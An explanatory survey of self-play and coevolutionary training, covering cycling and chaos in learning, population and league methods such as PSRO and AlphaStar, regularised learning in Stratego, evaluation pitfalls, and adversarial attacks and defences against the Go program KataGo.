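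Classic rock-paper-scissors between two players shows no chaos, but *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) found it when three players each played both of the others. Chaos leaves players worse off in some games but not in others. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that players in the zero-sum game of Sato and colleagues still earn the equilibrium amount on average. In the paper's own model, where agents share a resource and learn in fixed steps, they end up worse off.

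Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether such behaviour is typical of games with many moves. They generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 moves per player. Each player favoured the moves with the highest running payoff totals, and these totals lost a fraction $\alpha$ of their value at every step. Depending on the settings, the players' strategies settled, cycled, or changed chaotically. In the most complicated case, a move's probability could be high for a short time and then fall as low as $10^{-72}$.

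Players usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and old results faded quickly, but usually didn't when payoffs were unrelated and memory was long. Memory here means how slowly old scores fade, not whether players keep old opponents to train against. The most complicated paths came from long memory and partly opposed payoffs (a correlation of about −0.6), and Galla and Farmer say they don't know why. According to *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, chaos appears in two-player zero-sum games only in the limiting case where scores hardly fade at all, but with three or more players it appears across a range of settings.

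Random payoffs probably exaggerate the problem. When each rating is the average of 50 unrelated numbers, the ratings are all close together, so a random zero-sum table is almost entirely cyclic. Chess isn't like that, since a good player beats a beginner with almost any style.

### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the set of all possible strategies for a game people play to a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of about that strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at both ends because few strategies are so bad that they lose to everything, and few are nearly perfect. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles of intermediate strength, each good against some and poor against others.

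The DeepMind researchers first proved that very long cycles exist. In their construction, two Go players spend the opening placing stones on their own halves of the board, each in an order that encodes an identity number. Each then consults a prearranged table of which identity should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. The table can hold any pattern of results. Each half of the board has 180 points, which gives $180!$ possible orders, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for only 47 identities. Nobody would play this way, and the proof does not show whether learners run into such cycles.

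The evidence for the shape comes from samples of agents. For most of their nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents per game by varying a search program's random seed and how far it looked ahead. They made some agents play to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture over all the agents, set aside the agents in it as the strongest group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling strength and smaller towards both ends. The pattern was different in games that theorists had invented for study. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a fixed budget among several battlefields, the groups kept getting larger as strength increased.

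*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape for real-world Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the most rock-paper-scissors cycles at middle ratings. Both findings depend on which players are sampled. Even tic-tac-toe has more than $10^{567}$ strategies that behave differently, so 1,000 search programs are a tiny and rather uniform selection. Including more players of middling strength is also enough to produce more cycles at that level. The narrowing near the top seems plausible for chess and Go, but we can't tell from these samples how wide the middle is.

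The width matters because it affects how many opponents an agent needs. Suppose a game consists of rock, paper, scissors and a fourth move that beats all three. An agent that trains only against its last version can cycle through the first three forever, because each beats the one before. If it has to beat all three at once, it must play the fourth move. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this more generally for games that divide into layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. Once the training opponents include a whole layer, any strategy that beats them all must come from a higher layer.

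"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested whether larger populations avoid circling, using populations of different sizes drawn from its sampled agents. Each population began with the weakest agents. At each step, the weakest agent that could beat the population on average replaced the oldest member. Small populations went in circles in all the real games, but almost all populations above a critical size reached the best strategy. No population was large enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

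Nobody can calculate the critical size for a game like Go, because counting the widest layer would mean searching the whole game tree. But if the top does narrow, an agent that starts high up needs fewer opponents. Search or imitation of expert play can provide that start, which may be part of why AlphaGo Zero became so strong with plain self-play. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for several well-known game programs, although it depends on those programs having come close to the best possible play.

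### Robots that circled, and robots that didn't

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) changed the conditions of a single contest and found that strategies began to escalate instead of going in circles. They used small, wheeled Khepera robots in a walled arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could move twice as fast but had only infrared sensors with a range of 3–4 cm, and none covering its rear left and right. The predator won if it touched the prey within 50 seconds.

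Simple neural networks controlled the robots, and evolution set the strengths of their connections. Each side had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations, with each robot facing the best opponents from the previous ten generations. The best 20 robots on each side produced five slightly mutated offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano also ran this basic experiment on physical robots and saw similar performance, but their detailed results come from simulation.

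In the basic experiment, the best robots of late generations did no better on average, against opponents from the whole run, than those of early generations. The same strategies kept coming back:

1. The predator chased the prey, which worked against prey that stayed near a wall.
2. The prey switched to driving around fast, and the slower predator couldn't catch it.
3. The predator stopped chasing and waited for the prey to come close.
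4. The prey went back to keeping still, and a waiting predator never reached it. Chasing then paid again.

In the best run, the prey discovered fast driving in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. Predators found the waiting strategy in generation 10, gave it up after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57. The prey usually switched first, which Nolfi and Floreano attribute to its poor senses. Because it noticed the predator only at the last moment, it couldn't get much better at escaping, so suddenly changing its behaviour helped more than refining the old one.

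They tested this by giving the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and changing nothing else. Both sides now improved over the generations when measured against opponents from the whole run, although the prey generally did better. Testing robots against opponents from all earlier generations also reduced the circling, even when the prey had no camera.

Richer surroundings helped less. Avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so adding obstacles was expected to make a sudden change of strategy less likely to succeed if it destroyed that skill. When the original robots had to compete in five arenas with different shapes and obstacles, some runs showed clear progress, but average performance rose only slightly and only in the first 20 generations.

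In a further experiment, Nolfi and Floreano gave both robots light sensors and a lamp, put 13 obstacles in the arena, and tested whether the arms race had produced results that ordinary evolution couldn't match. They took the best prey from each of ten runs and evolved new predators from scratch against that one fixed opponent. In eight of the ten cases, the new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey caught it at least 25% of the time in nine cases. The new predators did worse because nearly all of them scored zero at the start, so selection couldn't distinguish between them.

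Evolving prey from scratch against the best predators, however, worked well. In the earlier set-ups, opponents evolved this way easily beat both predators and prey, including the robots that had shown steady progress. A simple specialist could defeat a champion that had become good against many opponents. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that for some tasks no single strategy works against every opponent, and that circling may then be the best a population can do.

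Game theory also suggests mixing strategies unpredictably, but each of these robots ran a fixed network with no built-in way to randomise. Nolfi and Floreano expect steady escalation only when a general solution exists and evolution can reach it by modifying what the robots already do. Otherwise, they argue, selection favours robots whose offspring can easily switch strategy, and it would favour robots even more if they could switch during their own lifetimes.

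## Memory, populations and regularisation as cures for circling

Nolfi and Floreano's robots circled through the same strategies less once they also had to face opponents from earlier generations. Many other remedies also keep old opponents in training, so that an agent can't get ahead by returning to a strategy that one of them already beats. Others change the learning rule so that play settles without keeping old opponents.

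### Responding to the whole past

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, an agent responds to the average of all play so far instead of to its latest opponent. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against its own record and keeps its current move until another would do strictly better. It plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, then rock nine times, and each later run is three rounds longer than the one before. The agent still goes in circles, but each round changes the average less as the record grows. The average has an exploitability of 0.3 after 10 rounds, 0.16 after 31, and 0.01 after about 6,600.

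*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) explains that the average policy's exploitability goes to zero in every two-player zero-sum game. The latest policy may not improve, so using the average still requires keeping the old policies. In a large game, each round also requires training a new policy, which is discouraging given that rock-paper-scissors took 6,600 of them.

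In 1997, Rosin and Belew applied a similar idea to evolved players with the hall of fame. In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, Casas (2015) describes how the best opponent of each generation enters a permanent archive, which new players must face as well as their current rivals. Rosin and Belew tested this on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, along with two other techniques. In fitness sharing, all the players that beat an opponent split the points for it, so a player earns more for beating an opponent that few others can beat. In shared sampling, players face only a few opponents. The sample starts with the previous generation's most successful opponent and adds others that can beat the players it lost to.

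According to Casas's summary, Nolfi and Floreano objected that a growing archive gradually shifts selection from beating current opponents to beating past ones. After 100 generations, the newest entry is only one of a hundred opponents. Fictitious play slows down for the same reason.

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes an alternative that uses held-out opponents. Agents evolve for a while against part of the competing population and are then tested against all of it. The method discards agents that improved against their training opponents but got worse against the others.

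### Choosing which opponents to answer

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight, including policies that no sensible opponent would still use. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the results decide the weights instead. Their algorithm, policy-space response oracles, builds up a population of policies for each player:

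1. Each player starts with a single policy that moves at random.
2. Every policy on one side plays every policy on the other, and the average scores go into a payoff table.
3. The algorithm treats the table as a small game in which a move consists of choosing a policy, and computes a mixture over each side's policies, for example the Nash equilibrium.
4. Each player trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. The mixture stays fixed during this training, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning method will do.
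5. The new policies join the population, and the process returns to the second step.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-move table is to play only paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can gain against it. This takes three policies instead of thousands of rounds, but the process has to add every strategy in the game before it finishes, which Lanctot and colleagues give as an example of the worst case. They cite evidence that the equilibria of many longer games need a smaller share of the available strategies.

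Several older methods differ only in the mixture they use at the third step. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives repeated best response, which circles forever in rock-paper-scissors. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights in a two-player game give double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues worried that responses to an equilibrium would be untested in situations that equilibrium play never reaches, so they gave every policy a minimum probability of being drawn.

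The payoff table needs an entry for every combination of policies, so 10 policies per player mean 100 entries with two players and 1,000 with three. Lanctot and colleagues built an approximation that needs less computation. It trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, and each level responds to a mixture of the levels below it. They tested it in a laser-tag game where agents saw only part of the map. When ordinary independent learners met partners from a different training run, their combined score was 34% lower than with their own partners on one small map and 72% lower on another. These learners had adapted to their own partners, even though every run used the same procedure. With ten levels of the new method, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

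The method did less well at reaching an equilibrium. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, both the full algorithm and the parallel version improved faster at first than a neural-network version of fictitious play, but they levelled off at a higher exploitability. They did win more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that training against a varied population taught these policies to recognise and exploit weak play, while fictitious play learned a safer average strategy. The better choice depends on whether the agent will face weak opponents or one that tries to exploit its mistakes.

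In a recent variant, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new policy as a program that people can read.

### AlphaStar's league

Google DeepMind's AlphaStar applied these ideas to StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only what their own units can see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how 12 agents trained together in a "league". Every agent began by imitating human games. Frozen copies of the agents regularly joined the league during training, and it grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

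Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each race in the game, and had to beat everyone. The others were exploiters, which had to find weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in the player's game, without trying to become good all-round players themselves.

The three main exploiters trained against the three main agents. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league and the exploiter restarted from a policy trained to imitate people. The six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Each had a 25% chance of restarting whenever it added a copy to the league, while the main agents never restarted. Restarting encouraged the exploiters to find different weaknesses, and it did no harm if their strategies were easy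 to beat.

The agents chose many of their opponents by how often those opponents still beat them. An opponent that the agent beat with probability $x$ usually got the weight $(1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An alternative weight, the variance $x(1-x)$ of the result, favours opponents at the agent's own level. The table below shows how often an agent would meet each of three frozen opponents under each scheme, with $p = 2$.

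| Agent's chance of winning | Equal weights | Hardest first, $(1-x)^2$ | Own level, $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

With equal weights, an agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth wins 99% of its games, so it has little reason to learn to beat the hundredth. With the hardest-first weights, it plays only that opponent. But these weights can also waste games on opponents far beyond the agent's level. Main exploiters that were winning less than 20% of their games therefore spent half their time playing earlier versions of the main agents, chosen with the own-level weights.

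Main agents played 35% of their games against the latest main agents and 50% against the whole league, weighted towards the hardest opponents. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. Vinyals and colleagues tested the reasons for this division in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and no exploiters. They compared the agents' Elo ratings, which measure overall strength, with their lowest win rate against any of their past versions.

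| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that lost most of its games against at least one earlier version of itself. Fictitious play produced an agent that forgot less but was much weaker. Training against a mix of the latest opponent and the hardest past ones avoided most of the forgetting without making the agent weaker. Adding main exploiters then raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

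The finished agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players with each of the three races. Vinyals and colleagues also computed the equilibrium mixture over all the players in the league at each point in training. This mixture gave most of its weight to recent players, which suggests that the league wasn't just going in circles. They acknowledge that the online games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is, because it played anonymously and opponents couldn't study it over repeated games. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that each trained towards a specific goal and were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, which had been free to look for any way to win.

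### Programs that fight all their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much memory alone can reduce circling, without a payoff table, exploiters or a computed mixture. It used Core War, a 1984 programming game in which short programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any location, including its opponent's code, and wins by making its opponent crash while it keeps running. Some warriors scatter crash instructions through memory, while others copy themselves or search for the opponent before attacking.

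Each round of Digital Red Queen evolves a new warrior to do well in a battle against all previous champions at once. In a battle between $N$ warriors, the simulator hands out $N$ points evenly over time and splits them among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5, so warriors gain by surviving and by eliminating others early. The best warrior of the round joins the list of champions and never changes after that.

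A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes the initial warriors and revises them. The search groups these programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one in each group, because a mediocre warrior of an unusual kind may lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues kept only one warrior overall, the search produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

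The first experiment trained against one fixed target at a time. For each of 294 human-written warriors, 1,000 steps of evolution were used to find a program that could beat it. Together, the champions beat or tied 283 of the 294, or 96.3%. A single warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% on average. But each evolved champion alone beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors, so the programs had mostly learned to beat their own targets.

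Kumar and colleagues then ran multiple rounds from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that played no part in the evolution. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of them. One of the best, which the language model named "Spiral Bomber Optimized v22", beat 80% and beat or tied almost 85%.

The researchers also varied how many previous champions each new warrior had to fight. Lengthening the history from one champion to ten reduced three-way cycles by 77%. This is good evidence that memory reduces circling, but weaker evidence that circling had prevented improvement, because warriors became more general at every history length, even when they fought only the latest champion. Every round also started its search from the code of all earlier champions, so old strategies remained available even when new warriors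 no longer fought them.

Champions from separate runs became more alike in how they performed against the human warriors, but their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak and visible only across many runs, and their fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a run, behaviour also changed less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this because each new champion is a smaller share of a growing set of opponents, as in the hall of fame. That doesn't explain the similarity between separate runs, which had different champions. Core War may have a good general strategy that can be programmed in many ways, but the similarity could also come from the language model, which was the same in all the runs.

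### Changing the learning rule

Regularisation adds a penalty that pulls an agent's policy towards a fixed reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues give the rule for one version, magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)}{\eta}\Big].$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions with high value. The second penalises distance from the reference policy $\rho$, with strength $\alpha$. The third penalises distance from the current policy $\pi_t$, so a smaller $\eta$ means a smaller step. Without the second term, the rule is multiplicative weights, which spirals away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors.

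The agent in the earlier example started with half rock, a quarter paper and a quarter scissors. One step of multiplicative weights with $\eta = 1$ moved it away from equilibrium, lowering the product of its three probabilities from 0.0313 to 0.0298. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an even mixture as the reference, the same step gives 44% rock, 33% paper and 23% scissors, and the product rises to 0.0336. Further steps bring the agent to equilibrium, where it stays. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the pull is too weak for a step of that size, and the product falls to 0.0309. Reducing $\eta$ to 0.1 makes the agent move inwards again, though slowly. Whether play settles therefore depends on the step size relative to the pull.

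The reference in this example happens to be the equilibrium. In most games it isn't, so a constant pull towards it makes play settle away from the equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepMind's program DeepNash avoids this. DeepNash adds the pull towards a reference policy to the game's rewards, trains until play in this modified game settles, then makes the resulting policy the new reference and repeats the process. In tests, the policies approached a Nash equilibrium without averaging over old ones.

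Stratego is a difficult test because each player arranges 40 pieces in secret, in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. DeepNash learned both the arrangement and the moves from self-play, without looking ahead during a game. Its developers said it had reached the level of human experts, and it won 42 of 50 counted games on an online site. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that few strong players still used the site by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9 at the 2023 world championship, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

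Sokota and colleagues built a successor, Ataraxos, that weakens the pull instead of moving the reference. Training starts with a strong pull and large steps, and both shrink over time so that learning stays stable while the policy becomes less tied to the reference. The program stayed weak if the pull was lowered too slowly. Lowering it too fast brought quick gains at first, but play became predictable, and the program stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

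Before each move, Ataraxos also estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations, and makes one more regularised update for that position. This search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty for moving away from the trained policy, the search lowered the rating to 1,733, because it found moves that worked only against the program's own way of playing.

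Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. Training cost less than $8,000. DeepNash trained on about 30 times as many games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at similar prices. Part of the saving came from a fast simulator. Versions of Ataraxos also beat three top players at Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego, and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

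Ataraxos did all this without a league or an archive of old opponents. One expert's failure to find a weakness is stronger evidence than a single win, but it doesn't measure exploitability. A program trained to beat Ataraxos might still find a weakness that Niemeijer missed.

### How much the elaborate methods add

Stratego is too large for anyone to compute exploitability exactly, so Rudolph and colleagues compared methods on five smaller games where this is possible: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games still have millions of distinct situations from a player's point of view.

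Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had dismissed ordinary policy-gradient methods too early. These methods adjust a policy directly towards actions that scored better than expected, and many studies of hidden-information games had used them only as weak baselines. The team tested magnetic mirror descent and two general-purpose methods, PPO and PPG. They compared these with the original policy-space response oracles, a neural-network version of fictitious play, the method behind DeepNash, and ESCHER, which is based on minimising regret separately in each situation.

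The researchers ran each method with 50 combinations of settings per game, three times each. They then reran the five best combinations ten times each with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs. The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and performed about equally well. Fictitious play and the DeepNash method sometimes matched them but usually did worse. Policy-space response oracles did poorly in most games, and ESCHER did poorly in all of them. Direct matches between the trained policies gave similar results.

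The three policy-gradient methods were simpler than the methods they were compared with, but they were still regularised. They all limit the size of each step and reward randomness in play, which acts much like a pull towards an even mixture. Rudolph and colleagues set this reward higher than is usual for single-agent tasks. The result therefore suggests that researchers can get much of the benefit of regularisation from standard tools with the right settings, not that unregularised self-play avoids circling.

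Regularisation has some theoretical support. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

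Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. Four of the five games are similar, and the comparison includes only one method from each older family, although dozens of variants exist. Training stopped after 10 million steps, a point at which early tests suggested that all the methods were still improving. That limit probably hurts policy-space response oracles most, because the method has to divide its steps among many separate policies. Because the team did the tuning itself and expected the older methods to lose, it published its settings and all the results for others to check.

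The comparison didn't include anything like AlphaStar's league, and exploitability in small games may not capture what a league adds. In StarCraft, an agent that fights well with ground units will at first do worse if it tries air units, so it may never learn to use them well through small improvements. An exploiter can specialise in such a strategy and force the main agents to deal with it. A learning rule that makes play settle doesn't supply strategies the agent has never tried.

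## Telling progress from change

In games too large for anyone to calculate exploitability, win rates are the easiest thing to measure, but we can learn little about either side from them because they depend on both.

Elo ratings make this easy to see. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, a player rated $R_A$ should score on average

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

against a player rated $R_B$. Suppose an attacker and a defender both start at 1,500 and both gain 400 points. The attacker wins half the contests before and half after, although it would now beat the old defender 91% of the time. If the attacker instead stays at 1,500 while the defender gets worse and drops to 1,300, the attacker's win rate climbs to 76%, and it has learned nothing.

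Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, distinguish a player's perceived performance from its performance on an external measure. For Hillis's sorting networks, the number of comparisons was an external measure, but most contests lack one, so researchers have to find substitutes.

### Matches between generations

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed saving the best individual from every generation and, after the run, playing each one against the best opponents from earlier generations. They called the result a CIAO plot, for "current individual versus ancestral opponents".

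A grid can show the results of contests between predators and prey, with a row for each generation of predators and a column for each generation of prey. Contests between contemporaries lie on the diagonal, where both sides change from one cell to the next. Along a row, only the prey changes, so the results are comparable. If the predators are improving, the newest one catches prey from every earlier generation. If the two sides are cycling through the same strategies, it may catch the latest prey, miss prey from twenty generations back, and catch still older prey.

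The method follows only the champions, so it can miss changes in the rest of the population. A more serious limitation is that all the opponents come from the same run, so an agent can outdo all its ancestors and still have a weakness that none of them could exploit, as Nolfi and Floreano's robots did.

### Why one rating isn't enough

Elo ratings, like ratings based on average scores, don't capture cycles. Suppose A wins 75% of its games against B, B wins 75% against C, and C wins 75% against A. If every pair plays equally often, all three players get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing, although one player in each pairing wins 75% of the games.

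The ratings also depend on how often each pair plays. If A and B play each other nine times for every game that either plays against C, the best-fitting ratings put A about 155 points above B and 78 above C. A's lead comes entirely from playing B more often. The ratings imply that A will beat C 61% of the time, but A still wins only 25% of those games.

This is why it was useful for Vinyals and colleagues to report each StarCraft agent's lowest win rate against its past versions as well as its Elo rating. A full table of who beats whom is even better, but it covers only the players in it. A good average can also hide other kinds of change, such as a language model's answers becoming more alike while its score rises.

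### Opponents from outside the race

One remedy is to test agents against opponents that weren't used in training, as Kumar and colleagues did with human-written Core War programs. Because these opponents don't change, a higher score against them means the agent has got better at beating them. But they include only strategies that somebody has already thought of. If researchers repeatedly select agents by their scores against the same opponents, those opponents gradually become part of the training.

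When both sides keep changing, control runs can help show whether either is improving. In one of the two studies in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents attacked and defended a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk three metres. The researchers also tested the robot with only the attacks, with only the defences, and with neither. They excluded from the scoring any attack that failed to disrupt the undefended robot, because its failure against a defended one wouldn't show that the defence had worked. They ran the contest only once, for eight generations, so a second run might have gone quite differently.

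The most demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to beat it. The result gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the players take turns going first, equilibrium play earns each side half the points, so an opponent that wins 97% of games shows that the agent can be held at least 47 percentage points below that. If the opponent fails, either the agent is robust or the opponent wasn't good enough at finding its weaknesses.

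Training such opponents also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less. Instead of training an opponent, it searches for situations where an agent goes wrong. Like the search in the Core War experiment, it deliberately collects different kinds of solutions.

### Disengagement and mediocre stable states

Disengagement happens when one side gets so far ahead that neither side learns. Watson and Pollack studied coevolution in a deliberately simple game in which each player is essentially a number and the larger number wins. If one population's numbers run from 80 to 90 and the other's from 10 to 20, every member of the first wins every contest, so selection doesn't favor a 90 over an 80, or a 20 over a 10. Random mutation then drives the changes on both sides, and the stronger population can get worse for a long time without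 losing a contest.

Bongard and Lipson describe this as a loss of selection pressure for both populations. Nolfi and Floreano's new predators had the same problem against expert prey. Watson and Pollack say that oscillation or failure can occur just because a player's strength has more than one dimension.

Disengagement is fairly easy to notice because the results are lopsided. A mediocre stable state, which Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described in 1998, is harder to spot. Both sides settle at a low level, and no small change helps either. Two tennis players who always serve to each other's forehand could be stuck this way. Neither has a backhand, so a good serve to that side would win the point, but their first attempts go into the net and they stop trying it. Each wins about half their matches, just as they would if both were improving.

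Matches against their earlier selves would show that the tennis players had stopped improving, but not whether they had mastered the game or had never learned to return a serve to the backhand. Only an opponent who can serve to the backhand would reveal which was true.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero, and its ordinary play is strong. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one when given a two-stone head start. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, people in the Go world had thought winning even one game would be a success.

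Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries had to win with legal moves. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access.

The adversary's network started with random weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't imitate KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength and learned very little, so Wang and colleagues started with early versions of KataGo and switched to later ones as the adversary's win rate rose. They then gave KataGo more search.

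The first adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory, and KataGo passed too early. Under the computer-Go rules that KataGo had trained on, territory with stray stones in it didn't count. The adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

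They then repeated the attack against the patched program and found a much deeper flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 steps before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

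A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. For comparison, the best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win with ordinary play.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs can beat the adversary, so no single rating can describe all of them. Wang and colleagues point out that this also contradicts the "spinning top" picture, in which cycles become rarer as players get stronger. KataGo is near the top by any ordinary measure, but it loses to a player far below it.

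As KataGo's ordinary play improved during training, it apparently also lost some weaknesses and gained others. An attack that worked on the finished program did poorly against a much earlier version, and an attack developed against that early version did poorly against later ones.

### Three attempts at a defence

People can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack, which suggested that a program could too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. They wanted a program that made no game-losing blunders a human would avoid and that nobody could learn to beat with little computation. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The search column gives the defending program's search steps per move.

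| Defending program | Attack | Search steps | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
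| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the same attack. The new version was harder to use against heavy search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the December 2023 attacker won 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps.

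The "gift" attack used a different flaw. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid recreating an earlier position. It had trained with this rule, and its network's input marked the moves that the rule made illegal. The developer added both new attacks to KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker that beat the May 2024 version.

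For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round, they trained the defender against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved defender. To maintain the defender's ordinary play, they had it play only 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

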